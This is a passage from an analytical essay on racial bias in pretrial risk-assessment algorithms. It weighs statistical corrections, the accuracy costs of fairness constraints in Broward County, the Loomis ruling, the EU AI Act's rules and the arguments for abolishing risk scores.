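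The accuracy gain came from correcting for the missing outcomes of people in jail, which reduced the error by about 12.5 percent on its own. Removing the racial gap then raised the error slightly, so fairness by this measure was not quite the "free lunch" the economists call it. The accuracy gain is also modest in absolute terms. The conventional model's error was 0.24, roughly what a court would get by giving every defendant the city's average risk.

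Few courts have hundreds of judges whose schedules allow researchers to estimate those missing outcomes. But the correction also left only a small, statistically insignificant gap when the economists built the model from released defendants alone. They don't know whether this result would hold outside New York.

### Two race-neutral designs

Yang and Dobbie have the narrower aim of removing the extra weight that an input such as a criminal record gains by standing in for race.

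Their "colorblinding-inputs" design includes race when estimating the weights, then scores everyone as if they had the average value for race. In their example with 50 Black and 50 white defendants, being Black added 33 points to the predicted risk. The design would instead add half of that, 16.5 points, to everyone's score, so race would no longer distinguish one defendant from another.

The "minorities-as-whites" design estimates the weights from white defendants only and applies them to everyone. This prevents patterns specific to Black defendants' records from affecting the weights, but it could overstate Black defendants' risk. Three arrests would count as a warning sign on anyone's record, although in Mayson's experience they meant little on a Black man's record in New Orleans.

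In Yang and Dobbie's tests on New York City data, both designs substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used formulas. Both still leave a gap, which Yang and Dobbie accept as race-neutral.

### The constitutional obstacle

All these corrections use race at some stage. When an American government classifies people by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny". Few policies pass this test, which requires a compelling purpose and a classification narrowly designed to achieve it.

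The subtraction method is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because a Black and a white defendant with identical files would get different scores. Under Yang and Dobbie's designs they would get the same score, since the developer uses race only to calculate the weights. Yang and Dobbie argue that this upholds equal protection better than current formulas do. Hellman also thinks the law may allow a developer to use race in deciding which other facts a formula should count.

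Arnold and colleagues describe another version of their correction that could reduce the legal risk. The developer changes the weights, rather than the inputs, until the gaps from different inputs cancel out. A formula built this way does not have to use the individual defendant's race, though leaving it out would probably make the formula somewhat less accurate.

These arguments remain largely untested in court. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions suggests that a correction that visibly adjusts scores by race would be hard to defend legally.

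### The price of equal error rates in Broward County

Some computer scientists would instead equalise error rates or detention rates between groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much this would reduce public safety.

They assume that all detentions are equally harmful, and that all violent crimes are equally harmful but worse than detention. They prove that if a court must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates across races, it does best by setting a separate risk threshold for each race. It might detain white defendants at a 10 percent risk and Black defendants only at 20 percent.

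The researchers then built their own risk model from ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants. A single threshold that detained 30 percent of defendants would detain 40 percent of the Black defendants and 18 percent of the white ones. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it would detain 32 percent of Black and 14 percent of white defendants. They compared this rule with others that detained the same total number of people:

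| Requirement | Share of detainees a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If the county detained 300 of 1,000 defendants, equalising false positive rates would mean releasing 42 higher-risk people and jailing 42 lower-risk people in their place.

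"Violent crime" here means arrests for violence within two years, a period longer than many cases last. The tradeoff also varies with the place and the outcome measured. In Kleinberg and colleagues' New York simulation, requiring equal jailing rates led to only about 2 percent more missed court dates than the unconstrained model. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest ways to reduce wrongful detention without separate thresholds. A county could collect better information, raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

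### Whether biased arrests explain the price

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, by Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai, argues that this loss of accuracy is largely an artefact of biased arrest data. Courts want to prevent crimes, but the models predict arrests. If arrest data exaggerate how much Black people offend, a fairness constraint could make a model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crimes. The apparent loss of accuracy would then be partly or entirely a measurement error. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a constraint could also overcorrect.

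The logic is sound, but its strength depends on the kind of arrest. Drug arrests exaggerate Black offending. The Broward estimate, however, uses arrests for violent crimes, which Fogliato and colleagues found do not generally exaggerate it and may slightly understate it. The argument is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the 7 percent figure, though it is a good reason to distrust estimates based on drug arrests.

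Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also conclude from experiments that race causes higher COMPAS scores and that models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. Neither conclusion follows from the experiments.

The file they call COMPAS's "training dataset" contains scores that COMPAS had already produced. ProPublica obtained them from Broward County, which had assessed people mostly in 2013 and 2014, long after Northpointe created the instrument. Each of the 60,789 rows is a score on one of three scales, for missing court, reoffending or violence, so the file covers roughly 20,000 assessments. It does not show what data Northpointe used to build COMPAS.

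In the file, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on the file, the ratio rose to 2.66. But their model was learning to imitate COMPAS. That undermines the claim about amplification, because the increase occurred in the imitation and doesn't show what COMPAS did to arrest data.

Models trained to imitate a risk score often exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose COMPAS rates 60 percent of young men and 40 percent of everyone else as high risk. If a model's only input is whether someone is a young man, and it always outputs the more likely label, it will rate all the young men as high risk and none of the others.

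The causal claim rests on three methods that try to compare Black people with otherwise similar people. They estimate that being Black raises the score by 12 to 19 percent. These methods isolate the effect of race only if they account for everything else that affects the score. According to the text, they controlled for criminal history, but the published list of variables, which covers facts such as age, sex, marital status and legal status, includes no measure of it. Longer criminal records could therefore explain some or all of the estimated effect. ProPublica's older regression, despite its faults, did adjust for prior offences.

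The experiments with fairness constraints are more useful, but their figures need clarifying. The article defines "false positive" in two opposite ways, and the rearrest rates make sense only if "positive" means low risk. On that reading, the model with equal rates of low-risk labels gave that label to 1,221 of 1,244 people, and its accuracy in predicting new arrests fell from 73 to 59 percent for Black people. It equalized the rates by labeling almost everyone low risk. That may be a defensible policy, but a court could follow it without a score.

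A second model, designed to bring error rates closer together, did better. These figures follow from the article's counts:

| | Standard model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 77% | 76% |
| Wrongly labelled high risk: Black | 27% | 8% |
| Wrongly labelled high risk: others | 10% | 3% |
| Labelled low risk, all groups | 65% | 82% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the gap in wrongful high-risk labels fell from 17 points to 5. But the adjusted model also labelled far more people low risk, and the number of them who had a new arrest rose from 151 to 261. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this increase because it counts wrongful high-risk and low-risk labels equally. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees fixed, so their estimate measures something different.

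Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue, independently of these experiments, that developers can often build several models that predict about equally well but have different racial gaps. A court that buys the first accurate model it sees may therefore be accepting a disparity it could have avoided with little or no loss of accuracy. Even with a better choice of model, a court that insists on equal error rates and jails as many people as before will probably see more arrests among the people it releases. The effect on crime, as opposed to arrests, is unknown.

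### Predicting only violence

Another proposal would keep the scores but restrict them to predicting violent crime, partly so that people are not jailed over drug arrests and missed hearings. The problem is that violence before trial is rare. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that typically 1 to 3 percent of released defendants, or fewer, have a new arrest for violence while awaiting trial.

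Twenty-seven researchers said in a statement that no available instrument could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019). Desmarais and colleagues reply that the instruments predict violence much better than chance.

Both can be right. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people and 20 are later arrested for a violent crime. An instrument flags the 100 people it rates riskiest, and six of the 20 are among them. Flagged people are almost four times as likely as the rest to be arrested for a violent crime, so the instrument does identify a higher-risk group. But a court that jailed all 100 would jail 94 people who would not have been arrested for one.

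According to The Intercept, judges in Cook County, Illinois, released many people whom the Public Safety Assessment had rated high risk, and 99 percent of them were not charged with a new violent crime. The share was virtually the same for people with lower scores. Judges may have jailed the most dangerous high scorers, which would make the score look less useful than it was. Even so, it is hard to justify jailing someone because of a label that is wrong so often.

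### Using scores only to release people

Mayson told The Intercept that scores work well for broad policy, such as deciding which kinds of defendants can go free without seeing a judge, but can't identify which individuals are dangerous enough to detain. This suggests a one-way rule under which a low score leads to release and a high score leads only to an ordinary hearing.

Such a rule would spare low-risk people even a few days in jail. But it would benefit white defendants more often wherever their average scores are lower, as Harcourt expected early release from prison to do.

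It is also difficult to keep a high score from counting against someone. In Virginia, judges seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation for leniency as a reason for a longer sentence. Upturn's *Why PATTERN shouldn't determine "priority release" during COVID* publishes civil rights groups' objections to a similar problem in federal prisons, where official guidance in 2020 gave priority for release during the pandemic only to people whom PATTERN, the prison system's risk instrument, rated minimum risk. When officials use an instrument to ration release, it can keep people in prison even if it doesn't recommend imprisonment.

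Legislators can also reverse the rule without changing the formula. The Intercept describes a Kentucky bill that would have required detention for people with high scores and made release optional for people with low ones. The bill died in committee.

### Disclosure and the Loomis case

Desmarais and colleagues argue that every defendant should see the score and how staff calculated it, and have a chance to contest its accuracy. But The Intercept reports that in some places neither the defendant's lawyer nor the public in the courtroom hears the score.

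In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the leading American case, Wisconsin's supreme court rejected a challenge to COMPAS's secret formula. The court reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers to the questionnaire and the public records it drew on. He still could not find out how much each answer or record counted toward his score.

The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

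- the company treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores use data about groups, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population;
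- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments' decisions, such as treatment and parole, and not for sentencing.

These warnings describe real weaknesses, but judges must guess how to account for them. A judge who reads that a score may overstate minority offenders' risk does not learn by how much, or whether it overstates the risk of the person in court. A judge who gives other reasons for a sentence may still have chosen it because of the score. Publishing the formula, as the PSA's developer does, would at least let defence lawyers check the calculation for mistakes.

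### The European rules

European Union law goes further than *Loomis* by banning some predictions. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids using AI systems to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime when the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

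The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Act permits law enforcement authorities to use other systems to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, but classes them as "high-risk" and imposes duties that include checking the data for bias, keeping records and ensuring human oversight. Those duties were to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

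Even if the Act applied in the United States, it might not cover every instrument that American courts use. It regulates AI systems, and a points table that a clerk can add up by hand may not be one. A ban on "AI" could therefore not apply to the simplest scores, even though their inputs still contain the racial gap.

### The case for abandoning the scores

In July 2018 more than 100 organisations signed a statement against using the instruments as a substitute for money bail. Vanita Gupta led the coalition behind it, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. She argued that arrests may reveal more about police and prosecutors than about the people arrested, according to Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018).

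The coalition also had a fallback position. Robinson and Koepke (2021) explain that many civil rights advocates oppose using risk scores before trial but want tight restrictions where courts keep them. Human Rights Watch's *California Judicial Council Pretrial Reform and Operations Workgroup* (2020) rejects any use of the scores.

Some former supporters changed their minds. In 2017 several public defenders' organisations endorsed validated instruments, but their *Joint Statement on Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) raised concerns that the instruments fail to address existing racial bias. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted the scores for years, withdrew its support in February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Risk Assessments* recalls the group's earlier theory that using scores and ending money bail would together reduce jail populations. The institute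 had come to believe that the scores deepen inequity because the data behind them reflect structural racism.

The case for abandoning risk scores rests partly on their effect on the debate about bail, since bad data alone would only justify collecting better data. The law professor Sean Allan Hill II makes this argument in *Bail Reform and the (False) Racial Promise of Algorithmic Risk Assessment*. American law once largely rejected jailing people before trial for crimes they might commit. Congress allowed it in Washington, D.C., in 1970 and throughout the federal courts in 1984, and Hill argues that predictions of future crime contributed to the dramatic growth in detention. Risk scores use data from that period and make the practice look objective, so officials debate how to predict danger more accurately instead of whether courts should jail people for predicted danger at all.

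This argument would hold even if Arnold and colleagues' statistical correction removed the whole racial gap, because the court would still be jailing unconvicted people on the basis of a forecast. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, similarly warns that algorithmic fairness narrows the questions people ask about justice, and that "fair" algorithms can reinforce discrimination.

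Hill's *Reading Bail Reform Through a Critical Race Lens* supports the political part of the argument by comparing two states. New York does not let judges base bail on dangerousness. Its reform coalition kept danger predictions and risk instruments out of its bill, and in April 2019 the state enacted mandatory release for most misdemeanors and non-violent felonies. California's constitution already allowed judges to consider public safety. A coalition there accepted risk scores in a bill, SB 10, but withdrew its support after amendments made the scores central to release and detention decisions.

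Two states can't establish a general rule, and New York City's courts still use a release assessment. New Jersey's jails held thousands fewer people after a reform that included the PSA, so scores don't necessarily prevent jail populations from shrinking. Hill's argument is more convincing as a warning about what legislators stop discussing once they have a formula.

### Judges predict anyway

Desmarais and colleagues wrote their article in response to the Pretrial Justice Institute. A familiar defense of scores is that judges predict from the same records anyway. Desmarais and colleagues add that state laws and bail schedules would still direct judges to consider those records if courts abolished scores. They call a return to unaided judgment a major step backward.

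That is a reason not to remove the score without changing anything else, but judges do not always do worse without one. In Dane County, the judge made about as many mistakes with the PSA as without it.

The abolitionists' main answer is that far fewer people should be eligible for detention. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for courts to release most people without a score and to detain someone only as a last resort, after a thorough adversarial hearing. The defence could then investigate, call witnesses and challenge the prosecutor's evidence. Colin Doyle, a lawyer at Harvard, told The Intercept that such hearings would make it "taxing to incarcerate someone", which is part of their purpose.

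Limiting who can be detained can reduce the harm from bias without making judges less biased. Suppose a court handles 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, and biased judges detain 300 of the Black defendants and 200 of the white defendants. A new law then makes only 150 people in each group eligible for detention. If judges detain the same share of eligible people in each group as before, they will detain 45 Black and 30 white defendants. Black defendants are still one and a half times as likely to be detained, but the difference between the groups falls from 100 people to 15.

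The benefit would be smaller if judges detained a larger share of the people who remained eligible. A rule based on the charge also gives more power to police and prosecutors, who choose the charge. If they bring eligible charges more readily against Black people, the disparity will move to an earlier stage that a bail judge can't see.

Abolitionists disagree with their opponents about how many people a court can release. Sakira Cook of the Leadership Conference told The Intercept that 95 percent of people could be "safely released". That figure is plausible if "safely" means without violence, but not if it means without any misconduct. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated that more than a third of New York City defendants would miss a hearing or be rearrested if judges released everyone. Most of that misconduct would not justify detention in Cook's view, because Cook defines danger as only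 a likely, near-term threat to a known person.

Desmarais and colleagues explicitly agree with the Pretrial Justice Institute that very few people should be eligible for detention, and that those people should get robust hearings. They disagree about whether risk scores help courts reach that goal and about what judges should do until then. A court can often drop a score on its own, but usually only a legislature can narrow eligibility. If a court drops the score before eligibility is narrowed, judges can still detain the same people.

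According to the California Budget & Policy Center, the American Bail Coalition, an industry group, led a petition to put California's SB 10 on the ballot. Some civil rights groups also opposed the law, though for the opposite reason. Voters rejected it in November 2020. The state kept money bail, and many counties continued to use their risk instruments.
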